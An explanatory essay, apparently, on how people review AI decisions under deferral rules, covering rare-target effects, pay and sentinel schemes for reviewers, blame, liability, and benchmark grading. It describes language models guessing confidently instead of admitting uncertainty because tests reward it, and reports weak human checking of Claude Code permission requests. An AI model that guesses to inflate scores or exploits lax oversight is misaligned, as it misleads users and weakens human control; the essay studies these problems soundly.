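The insurer's calculation rightly uses the clerk's accuracy on hard claims rather than her average, but she may tire sooner when every claim is hard. The clinicians' ratings suggest that a deferral can also make a case feel harder. On a four-point scale, they rated difficulty at an average of 1.17 with no model, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with deferrals. These differences are small, and we can't tell whether they affected the clinicians' decisions.

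Routing can still improve people's work. In an experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023, *Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI system delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. The researchers attribute the improvements to people feeling more capable.

### A different mix of cases

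Routing also changes how often each answer is the correct one. Perhaps 40% of the claims that reach the clerk are invalid, compared with 10% of all claims. In other settings, routing can leave people looking for something very rare. In the Aberdeen screening study, the senior readers found only 11 cancers in 1,345 extra checks.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed this with practising radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service, where about 1% of scans then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. They also raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy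 scans, compared with 20% in the clinic, though this difference could have been due to chance.

The clinic and the laboratory session differed in more than the share of cancers, so that share may not fully explain the difference in results. But the radiologists believed that the planted scans came from real patients, which should have made them more careful in the clinic. All six readers in the later session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible.

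Laboratory research explains part of this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before they reported one, but they were not consistently worse at telling targets from other objects. The increase in the evidence they wanted was larger when the share of targets fell further. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which can mean that unremarkable results went unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

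A shift of this kind could affect breast cancer screening under the Swedish rule. Radiologists found cancer in about 7% of the women given the model's highest score and in about 0.1% of the rest, well below the 0.5% typical of ordinary screening in that trial. Because cancer is so rare in the low-score group, radiologists might miss more of the few cases there, and only one radiologist reads each of those scans. The trial didn't measure this, and knowing the scores may also have affected the radiologists' decisions.

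*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on deferral itself, found the opposite pattern. Its 226 participants classified 150 deferred photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Accuracy averaged 75% among people who received equal numbers of each kind and 65–66% among those who received 90% of one kind and 10% of the other.

People were less accurate on a kind of galaxy the more common it was. They correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when one in ten photographs showed one, 72% when half did, and 62% when nine in ten did. In the overall statistical test, the type of mix had no significant effect on accuracy, probably because gains on the rare kind offset losses on the common kind. But an organisation would still see more errors, because most of its cases are of the common kind.

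Pesenti and colleagues compare this to a student who has answered "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam and begins to doubt that the next answer is also "B". With the uneven mixes, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong to do so. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Feedback may account for the difference between the two patterns. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger reluctance to report rare targets when people learned the right answer after every case, because each confirmed absence reinforces the expectation that targets are rare. They also cite classification experiments in which people without feedback became more willing to give the rare answer. The people sorting galaxies received no feedback. Radiologists don't get it after each scan either, but they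 know from training that cancer is rare. Claims clerks may have neither feedback nor a clear idea of the mix of cases, so an insurer can't assume which way their errors will shift.

The mix of cases people receive can change a lot even when nobody intends it. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral systems on chest X-rays, only 3.2% of which showed the target condition. When the systems deferred a tenth of cases, they sent people between 38% and 48% of the X-rays that showed it. If 3.2% of new X-rays also showed the condition, about 12–16% of those sent to people would have it.

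### Why a deferral message helped in one experiment and did harm in the other

The clinicians' baseline came from cases they treated before they had heard of the model, whereas everyone who looked for animals in photographs had already practised with the model. Even when a photograph carried no message, they knew that the model sometimes deferred. The 58.4% therefore does not measure how people work without a model. The experiment found that one message was better than none, but it did not show that people with the message did as well as they would have alone.

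The two tasks also differed in what people had to do after a deferral. Someone looking at a photograph had one question to answer and saw no other predictions, so the message mainly prompted her to look again, which can reveal an animal behind a bush. The clinician saw the message beside scores for other conditions, which may have made the deferred condition seem less likely, and more thought would not necessarily correct that impression.

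The two results may be more alike than the accuracy figures show. Bondi and colleagues did not report missed animals and false alarms separately, so people may have made more errors of one kind while making fewer overall. Among the clinicians, the harm was much clearer in missed treatments than in accuracy.

Neither experiment varied these features to see which mattered. To test this, researchers could ask clinicians to judge a single condition after a deferral and show only half of them the scores for other conditions. Until someone runs that test, an insurer should be more cautious about a system that defers on part of a claim than about one that defers on the whole claim. If the software marks the date, policy number and amount as correct but leaves the clerk to decide whether the treatment was necessary, the three ticks could make the clerk less likely to question the treatment.

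### What to measure before trusting a simulation

A designer should compare reviewers working under the proposed rule with reviewers who decide the same cases in their ordinary work, with no sign of a model. The first group should see the real deferral message and the real mix of routed cases, because either can change the result. The deferrals should come from the rule the organisation plans to use, since a rule based on known answers would make the system look better than it is. Assigning cases to the two groups at random prevents one group from receiving easier ones.

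Detecting a drop in people's accuracy takes more cases than a designer might expect. Suppose the clerk's accuracy on hard claims falls from 85% to 78%, the same 7-point drop as the clinicians'. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the insurer would need about 480 hard claims in each group. Only a tenth of claims are hard, so it would have to collect about 9,600 claims in total. A drop of this size would cost the insurer $700 per 1,000 claims, but sending the hard claims to the clerk would still cost less than letting the model decide every claim.

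The designer should count each kind of error separately, because costs can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose 60 of 100 hard claims are valid, a wrong refusal costs $400 and a wrong payment costs $100. Before the rule, the clerk wrongly refuses six claims and wrongly pays nine, at a total cost of $3,300. Under the rule, she treats a deferral as a warning about the claim, so she wrongly refuses 12 and wrongly pays three. She is still 85% accurate, but her errors now cost $5,100.

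If the results are disappointing, the designer can change the message before abandoning the rule. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that deferred cases may include far more of one kind than another. They did not test this warning, and the clinicians' experience with a one-off explanation is a reason to try it on reviewers before adopting it.

Once the rule is in use, the organisation can keep measuring how well people decide routed cases by hiding sentinel cases, which have known answers, among the real ones. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, record numbers and medical histories for their planted mammograms, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

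Sentinel cases can also improve performance. The obvious remedies for missed targets have a poor record. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven, including pairs of searchers and enforced delays, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered 50 test images with known targets among 250 ordinary ones. People then found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. The benefit appears to come from making targets seem more common, and it was greatest for real targets of the kind used most often in the test images, so an insurer that planted only forged invoices might not help its clerks much with inflated ones.

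This benefit makes the measurement harder to interpret. If planted cases make targets seem more common, reviewers will do better during the test than they would without it. Evans and colleagues limited the problem by planting only 100 scans in nine months, but that was only about eight per radiologist. An insurer that wants a reliable figure for each clerk would have to plant far more, and should then keep planting at the same rate for as long as it relies on the result.

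## Why might reviewers stop trying, and can pay prevent it?

As the model improves, a clerk's careful checking changes the outcome less often, so she is more tempted to skip it. Her employer can give her more authority or change how it pays her. In theory, paying her for accuracy becomes prohibitively expensive as the model improves, while paying her for catching planted errors does not. Experiments have found that people often approve a machine's output with little checking, but there is much less evidence on whether a bonus for catching planted errors would prevent this.

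### How authority affects effort

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans asked who should make the final decision when the answer affects how hard a person works. They adapted Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model of bosses and subordinates, with a machine doing the boss's share of the research.

Suppose a clerk must choose among several ways to settle a complicated claim. One is best for the insurer and gives it a payoff of B. Another is best for the clerk, perhaps because it involves less paperwork, and gives her a payoff of b. Other options are bad enough that nobody would choose at random, and leaving the claim alone gives the insurer and the clerk nothing. At first, nobody knows which option is which. The clerk chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which reduces her payoff by g(e), and she learns which option is which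 with probability e. The machine identifies the options with probability E, without reducing either payoff, and always picks the one that is best for the insurer.

The model also has two parameters for how far the clerk's and the insurer's interests agree. The insurer gets a share α of its best payoff if the clerk's favourite option goes ahead, and the clerk gets a share β of hers if the insurer's favourite does.

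When the clerk has authority, she picks her favourite if she has found it and otherwise accepts the machine's answer. The expected payoffs are:

insurer = eαB + (1 − e)EB

clerk = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

When the machine has authority, its answer stands whenever it has one, and the clerk's answer counts only when it has none:

insurer = EB + (1 − E)eαB

clerk = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The clerk adds effort until a little more would cost her as much as it would gain her. If g'(e) is the cost of that extra effort, she stops where:

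(1 − Eβ)b = g'(e), if she has authority

(1 − E)b = g'(e), if the machine has authority

Since β is at most 1, the clerk works at least as hard when she has authority as when the machine does. Either way, she works less as the machine improves, because her work is more likely to be wasted if the machine has authority, and she can rely on the machine's answer when she finds nothing if she has authority herself.

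For example, suppose b = B = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and the cost of effort is e²/2, so g'(e) = e.

| Machine's chance of finding the answer (E) | Effort, clerk has authority | Effort, machine has authority | Insurer's payoff, clerk has authority | Insurer's payoff, machine has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
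| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.952 |

A machine that finds the best answer 80% of the time leaves this insurer worse off than having no machine, because the insurer loses more from the clerk's reduced effort than it gains from the machine. With these numbers, the insurer should do without a machine until E reaches about 0.89, and then give the machine authority. Athey and colleagues' shortcut formula for choosing who gets authority inverts the ratio of the two effort levels, so comparing the payoffs directly is safer.

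The result depends on the clerk wanting nearly the same thing as the insurer. If α were 0.5, the insurer would get only 0.50 without a machine, but 0.82 if it gave authority to a machine with an E of 0.8.

Athey and colleagues found that an organisation might want a worse machine. If the clerk has authority and the machine tends to choose options she dislikes, she will work harder to avoid accepting them. They call this "antagonistic AI". In the example with E at 0.8, a machine whose answers were worth nothing to the clerk would raise her effort from 0.6 to 1 and the insurer's payoff from 0.86 to 0.90. But the insurer could get the same 0.90 by switching the machine off. Such a machine is better than none only if the clerk would sometimes fail to find an answer even without a machine, so that a backup is worth having. Qi and Wang cite a related finding by Guan and colleagues (2025) that the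 most accurate machine may not produce the best results once people respond to it.

In this model, the clerk chooses her effort before anyone knows whether the machine has an answer. Under a confidence threshold, the machine goes first and she receives only the claims it could not settle. Her work then matters every time, so her condition becomes b = g'(e) and her effort returns to 1. The insurer gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, better than any result in the table. Athey and colleagues do not analyse this order of work, but the result follows from their payoffs. It is a good argument for sending a reviewer only the cases the machine cannot settle, instead of asking her to work on all of them alongside it.

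The argument assumes that the machine always detects when it has no answer. A real model is sometimes confident and wrong. Those errors get through unless somebody checks the model's confident claims, which is the hardest work to motivate.

### Why paying for accuracy becomes so expensive

Employers can encourage reviewers to keep trying by paying them more when they are right, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes harder as models improve. They called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As Knowledge at Wharton explains, when a model rarely fails, its reviewer must put effort into reading output that is almost always correct. The pay needed to keep her vigilant therefore rises steeply as her vigilance becomes less necessary.

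Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a reviewer sees the machine's answer, which is wrong with probability p. She notices and corrects a wrong answer with probability q(e), which rises with her effort e. That effort costs her c(e). If she makes no effort, she submits the machine's answer and is right with probability 1 − p.

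Suppose she receives a reward R for each correct case. Her expected payoff is:

R × (1 − p + p × q(e)) − c(e)

Her effort makes no difference when the machine is right, so it affects her reward only through the term p × q(e). She stops adding effort where R × p × q'(e) = c'(e). In the simplest case, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this becomes e = R × p. To keep her effort at 0.5, where she catches half the machine's errors, the employer must set R = 0.5/p.

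| Machine's error rate | Reward per correct case | Expected pay per case | Errors caught per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 |

Each time the machine's error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level, the pay per case rises about tenfold and the clerk catches a tenth as many errors. The cost of each caught error therefore rises about a hundredfold, from 95 to 9,950 and then to almost a million. Most of this money pays her for cases the machine would have got right.

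Yin and colleagues proved two theorems about the pay needed to keep a reviewer's effort above any fixed level, if she doesn't mind risk. When pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct cases, her expected pay must be at least a constant divided by p. The second theorem covers any payment rule that depends only on which cases she got right and never pays less for getting more right. Under such a rule, her expected pay must be at least a constant multiplied by the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 10% to 1%, the first minimum rises tenfold and the second doubles, but both grow without limit as p approaches zero.

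Spot checks on ordinary cases do not solve the problem. An insurer might verify a random 5% of claims and pay the clerk only for those. With an error rate of 1%, keeping her effort at 0.5 would require paying her 1,000 for each verified claim she got right. Her expected pay would still be 49.75 per claim, because 99 out of 100 checks would fall on claims where her effort made no difference. Paying clerks when they agree with one another doesn't help either, since two clerks who copy the machine will always agree.

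Large batches help more than the theorem might suggest. Suppose the clerk receives a single bonus of about 82 if she gets 100 claims in a row right, and nothing otherwise. With an error rate of 1%, this holds her effort at 0.5 and costs the insurer only about 0.50 per claim. The theorem still holds, because it describes what happens to a given payment scheme as p keeps falling. With the same batch size, the cost would rise to about 5 per claim at an error rate of 0.1% and to about 50 at 0.01%. In practice, the insurer would also have to learn the truth about every claim, and even at the 1% error rate, a clerk who works exactly as intended would lose the whole bonus 39% of the time.

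According to Knowledge at Wharton, companies facing this problem may delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It also suggests that a machine with predictable failures would be a more attractive option. Suppose the machine is wrong on 1% of claims, but every error falls within a tenth of them that the clerk can recognise, such as claims with handwritten invoices. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough. For every 100 claims, the insurer pays about 48 and catches as many errors as it would by paying 4,975 to have them all checked.

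A good allocation rule creates the same advantage. If it sends the clerk a small group of claims that contains most of the model's errors, she has a reason to work on them. The insurer's 100 hard claims are an example, because the model gets 40% of them wrong. The difficulty remains for the easy claims, where a reviewer would find an error in only one claim out of 50.

### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

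Yin and colleagues proposed paying the clerk for sentinel cases instead. In each one, the employer makes sure the machine's answer is wrong and pays the clerk a bonus if she corrects it.

Her extra effort can now earn the bonus on any sentinel, however rarely the machine fails on ordinary cases. Under the same simple formulas, her effort equals the share of sentinels times the bonus. If 5% of cases are sentinels and the bonus is 10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whether the machine's error rate is 10% or 0.1%. She corrects half the sentinels, so her bonus averages 0.25 per case.

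Sentinel cases let the insurer buy effort at a fixed cost even when the machine is very good, but that effort may not be worth the cost. Suppose these amounts are in dollars and each error costs the insurer $100. The bonuses for every 100 ordinary claims then come to about $26. With an error rate of 1%, the clerk catches half an error per 100 claims on average, which saves $50. With an error rate of 0.1%, she saves only $5, so the insurer should pay for less checking, or none.

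The bonus also fails if the clerk can recognise the sentinels, because her effort on a case depends on how likely she thinks it is to be one. If she puts that chance at 4% instead of 5% for ordinary cases, her effort on them falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can pick out every sentinel, she will work on those, collect the bonuses and let everything else through unchecked. The insurer would then see excellent results on the sentinels and no sign that she had stopped checking the other cases.

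An employer can make sentinels by altering the machine's output, for example by changing the amount on a claim. It can make as many of these as it likes, but clumsy alterations are easy to spot. It can also reuse old cases where the machine made a mistake. These look natural, but a good machine makes few mistakes to reuse. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing both kinds. They also point out that sentinels need not perfectly copy natural errors if finding an error takes most of the work, as in proofreading.

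The model assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. But a real clerk who earns a bonus for correcting errors might reject valid claims in the hope that some are sentinels. An insurer that adopts this scheme should therefore also count her false alarms when setting her pay.

A planted error must also never reach a real person. If the insurer changes the model's answer on a real claim from "pay" to "refuse" and the clerk misses it, the software has to intercept the refusal before a letter goes to the customer, and somebody has to confirm regularly that it does. Using invented customers avoids part of the risk, but the system must still not send money to a forged invoice. The weapons that airports project into X-rays of bags exist only on the screen, so missing one lets nothing dangerous onto a plane.

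Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on an opinion survey and on protein data. To reach the same precision, it needed about 80% less money than the comparison methods on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins. But the reviewers were simulated, and they responded to pay as the formulas predict. In another test, the simulated reviewers made only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives. These tests show that the scheme would save money if people behaved roughly as the theory assumes, but only an experiment with real reviewers could establish whether they do.

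### When employers stop paying for careful work

An employer may decide that careful work is no longer worth paying for. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, studied what happens when AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. They argue that this pattern fits recent evidence from writing and customer support, where AI tools help weaker workers most.

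In the model, careful work always succeeds, while careless work succeeds with probability q. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a wage w only if the work succeeds. Careful work costs the worker H and careless work costs her L. She chooses careful work only if w − H is at least q × w − L, so the wage must be at least (H − L)/(1 − q).

Suppose a successful case is worth $100 to the insurer, and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. Before AI, careful work costs the clerk $10 and careless work $6. The insurer must pay $4/0.2 = $20 to get careful work, and keeps $80. If it settled for careless work, it would pay only her $6 cost and keep $74 on average. So the insurer pays for careful work.

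Now suppose AI cuts the cost of careful work to $9 and of careless work to $2. The wage needed for careful work rises to $35 (the $7 difference divided by 0.2), which leaves the insurer $65. Careless work leaves it $78, so it switches to paying for careless work. Its profit is $2 lower than before AI, and the clerk's pay, which used to exceed the cost of her effort by $10, now only covers it. Careful work would still create more total value, but the insurer would have to give too much of that value to the clerk.

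This result depends on AI widening the gap in effort between careful and careless work. However, Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, found that a similar free-riding effect can raise workers' pay. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so employers have to offer more to keep workers from shirking.

### Do people behave as the theory predicts?

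*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, proposes that better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a good algorithm might lead to worse results than a mediocre one. In an early test of this idea, a field experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job and randomly gave them AI of different quality. On average, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard's D3 Institute. In a critical discussion of the experiment, Jason Collins (2024) reports that the lower-quality AI was 75% accurate, and that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and did not improve with practice.

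This fits the theory, but a recruiter who checks a better machine less is not necessarily making a mistake. If the machine is right more often, each minute of checking finds fewer errors, so the time may be better spent elsewhere. The evidence on the harm from reduced effort is also mixed. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, reduced effort lowered accuracy very little on average.

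Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested different kinds of pay directly. They began by working out when a person who wants to maximise her own payoff will accept a machine's answer. She receives a reward γ for being right, pays a penalty β for being wrong (unrelated to the β in the authority model), and bears an effort cost λ if she solves the case herself. She accepts the machine's answer if:

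machine's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the clerk would be right 90% of the time and the model 82%, so she ought to decide for herself. If doing so costs her $1 of effort and the difference between being right and wrong is worth $10 to her, the last term is 0.1. She then accepts any answer that is at least 80% likely to be right, including this one. She has no bias and knows both accuracies exactly, but the improvement isn't worth the effort to her. A bonus for each case she solves correctly by herself would remove the problem if it equalled λ divided by her chance of being right, here about $1.11.

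The experiment gave 180 people up to five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could accept the answer or go to another screen and choose for themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they solved the photograph themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for solving photographs on which the AI had low confidence. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

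| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but much of the apparent independence was fake. Many people with the flat bonus chose to solve a photograph and then gave the AI's answer anyway, and some said they did so to collect the money. An employer that measured independence by how often reviewers clicked "decide myself" would have wrongly judged the flat bonus a great success.

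The effect on accuracy was small and uncertain. Holstein and colleagues report both differences in overall accuracy as statistically significant, but each was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. The gain of about seven points on photographs where people tend to beat the AI is more interesting, because the targeted bonus was meant to work there, but it was still only a quarter of a standard deviation. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported more mental strain. Multiplying their accuracy by the number of photographs they completed gives roughly 15 correct answers each, compared with 16 without a bonus and 17 with the flat one. An employer with a long queue might therefore do better with a less accurate scheme that gets more photographs right in total.

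A more recent example comes from software developers who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, since most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Reading a plan has an obvious benefit because it determines what the user will get, while a single command is usually one of dozens and almost always harmless.

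To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. At one point in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it, which makes this a good example of a harmless sentinel case. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

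An automatic check blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Requiring both to approve every request would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the automatic check alone.

Real users might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a bad command would have done them little harm. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review was weak. The testers received no bonus for catching dangerous commands, so the study shows how badly people can check when their errors don't affect them, but not whether the scheme proposed by Yin and colleagues would have helped.

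Many users already avoided some or all of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them entirely, and almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands in advance. Reviewers who can change the rule may remove the checks altogether.

### When agreeing is the safe choice

Besides pay, a reviewer may worry about who will be blamed for a mistake. If she overrides the model and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone, but if she follows the model and it is wrong, she can point out that her employer chose it and told her to use it.

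Suppose the clerk is right about a certain kind of claim 90% of the time and the model 80%. If every mistake brought her the same blame, she would override the model whenever they disagreed, because she is wrong half as often. But suppose she gets three times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong agreement. If the blame for a wrong agreement is 1, her expected blame is 0.2 for agreeing and 0.3 for overriding. She therefore agrees, even though she knows her own judgement is better.

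Stricter punishment doesn't correct this if it applies to both kinds of mistake. If the employer doubles the blame for every error, the clerk's expected blame becomes 0.4 for agreeing and 0.6 for disagreeing, and she still agrees because the ratio between the two hasn't changed. She also has no reason to open the receipts if she will agree with the model whatever they show. Blame can therefore lead to the same quick approvals as laziness or excessive trust, and may be one reason for fast sign-offs on insurance denials.

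Albright gives this kind of explanation for why bail judges followed lenient recommendations. But the judges may instead have found the recommendations persuasive, and it is hard to distinguish the two explanations using only the judges' decisions.

An employer can reduce the imbalance by examining agreements as closely as overrides. Many organisations would find this unnatural, because overrides stand out in the records while agreements look like normal work. Sentinel cases, in which the model is wrong, also help. Agreeing with the model on one is recorded as the reviewer's mistake, so agreement is no longer always safe.

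### Professional duty and liability

The discouraging results about pay assume that an employer can reward the clerk but cannot take money from her. With an error rate of 1%, a reward of 50 for each correct case keeps her effort at 0.5 and costs the employer 49.75 per case. A fine of 50 for each error she lets through has the same effect on her effort, because the difference between being right and wrong is still 50. But she would pay the fine on only one case in 200, an average of 0.25 per case, and the employer would pay no reward.

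Few employers could impose such fines on clerks, and those that did would have to raise basic wages to keep anyone in the job. But many professionals already face similar penalties. A doctor who misses a cancer may face a lawsuit or an investigation by her regulator, and she may feel terrible about it even if nobody else finds out. These consequences give her more reason to avoid errors, without anyone having to pay her extra for the thousands of cases that go well.

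Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include such losses in a model of a worker who can do a task herself, give it to AI, or give it to AI and check the result. The net benefit to her of checking is:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that she finds the error × value to her of correcting it − cost of checking

The value to a reviewer of correcting an error depends on her stake in the case, meaning what she gains from success plus what she loses from failure. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Measured in the same units as her stake, checking a case takes 1 unit of effort and finds 80% of errors, while redoing a case takes 2 units and succeeds 90% of the time. Checking is then worthwhile if her stake is above 30. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, her stake must be above 141. A doctor whose career is at risk may still have a stake well above 141,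 but as the AI improves, checking will stop being worthwhile much sooner for a clerk who risks only a mild reprimand.

Huang and colleagues also found that a slightly better AI system can make a worker switch suddenly from doing every task by hand to passing all of them to the AI without checking. The benefit of delegating is the same for each task, so as soon as delegating becomes slightly better for her than manual work, it is better for every task. She is better off because she saves so much effort, but her employer may be worse off even though the technology has improved.

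The paper uses records of a clinician reading chest X-rays to show how real data could fit into its model. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 findings right in 17 of 38 cases and averaged 172.5 seconds per case. With the AI's output, the clinician averaged 116.8 seconds and got 15 cases right, while the AI alone got 14 cases right. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and one person's results are weak evidence about clinicians in general. Still, they are a reminder that professional training doesn't guarantee a thorough check of the machine's answer.

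Other evidence suggests that professionals keep using their own judgement. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial cleared most of the women with the very highest scores despite their instructions, and bail judges kept overriding the algorithm, though mostly badly. The radiologists and judges had responsibilities that the paid testers in Anthropic's study did not. But they also differed in training, working conditions and the kind of cases they saw, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of their independence came from duty or fear of liability.

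Liability can distort decisions as well as encourage effort. If a doctor can be sued for a missed cancer but rarely for an unnecessary recall, the easiest way to protect herself may be to recall more women rather than read each scan more carefully. A clerk punished only for paying fraudulent claims can protect herself by refusing honest ones. Penalties need to reflect the harm from both kinds of error, which is difficult when one kind is much easier to discover.

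An employer that can observe checking can also reward it directly. In Huang and colleagues' model, such a reward makes workers more likely to check what they delegate, though the effect depends on their ability. The flat bonus in the photograph experiment shows the danger of rewarding behavior that only looks like checking. An insurer would have to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without checking, such as the vet's answer to a specific question about the treatment.

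Neither rewards nor penalties can make up for a lack of time. Huang and colleagues found that limiting the time available could make a thorough check impossible, and that workers shifted towards delegating with less verification. If the clerk has two minutes for each claim and a proper check takes ten, a heavier penalty makes her job riskier, but she still can't check the claims properly.

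## What does the rule reward the model and its maker for?

A fixed rule makes some measures of a model's performance easy to improve without improving the model. In the example with 1,000 claims, the same model gets 90.3% of the claims it decides right if it defers none, 93.7% if it defers the hard ones, and 98% if it defers the middling ones too.

### What a buyer should ask for

The 98% is the model's accuracy on automated cases, often called selective accuracy. It means little without the coverage, the share of all cases that the model decides. A model that decided only the simplest claim in every thousand might never make a mistake, but it would save the insurer almost nothing. The buyer also needs to know the accuracy of the whole system, which counts the clerk's decisions as well as the model's.

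| Claims the model defers | Coverage | Accuracy on automated claims | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Hard | 90% | 93.7% | 92.8% |
| Hard and middling | 60% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| All | 0% | None to measure | 92.5% |

The accuracy of the whole system isn't enough by itself either, as the last row shows. A model that deferred every claim would appear to be 92.5% accurate, which is higher than the real model's accuracy alone, but the clerk would be making every decision.

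Suppose a second maker offers a model that decides the 900 easy and middling claims and gets 96% of them right. Its advertised accuracy would be lower than the first maker's 98%. But with the clerk deciding the hard claims, the second system makes 51 errors, compared with 57 for the first. At the insurer's prices, it costs $6,100 instead of $9,700. A maker can choose the level of coverage at which it quotes accuracy, so the buyer should ask for accuracy at several levels, measured on the buyer's own claims.

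The buyer should also find out how often the model would have been right on the claims it deferred. If the rate is 60%, as on the hard claims, the clerk has plenty to correct. If it is 95%, the model is probably deferring too much, and the clerk is spending her time on claims the model could have decided. A maker that sells on selective accuracy has a reason to let this happen, because each doubtful claim that goes to the clerk raises the advertised accuracy.

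### Tests that reward guessing

Public tests of language models usually reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average by guessing, and zero by answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that under this grading "I don't know" is never the best response, however uncertain the model is.

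"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its scoring guide suggests that saying "I don't know" may earn less than a passable answer that contains a false claim.

For example, suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets six right. The model that guesses scores 76 points and the other scores 70, even though the guesses include 24 wrong answers. An insurer would probably prefer the model with the lower score, because the insurer could send the 30 unanswered questions to a person.

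Kalai and colleagues would take points away for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t, and each wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t.

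| Points lost per wrong answer | Answering pays above | Score of the model that admits ignorance | Score of the guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 75% | 70 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 70 | −140 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

An insurer can work out the right penalty from its own costs. A hard claim costs $25 on average if the clerk decides it: $10 for the review and $15 for her errors. If the model decides the claim correctly, the insurer saves that $25. If the model gets it wrong, the insurer loses $100, which is $75 more than the clerk's average cost. A wrong answer therefore loses three times as much as a right answer saves, so the penalty should be 3 and the threshold 75%. On middling claims the clerk is more accurate and costs only $20, so the penalty should be 4 and the threshold 80%.

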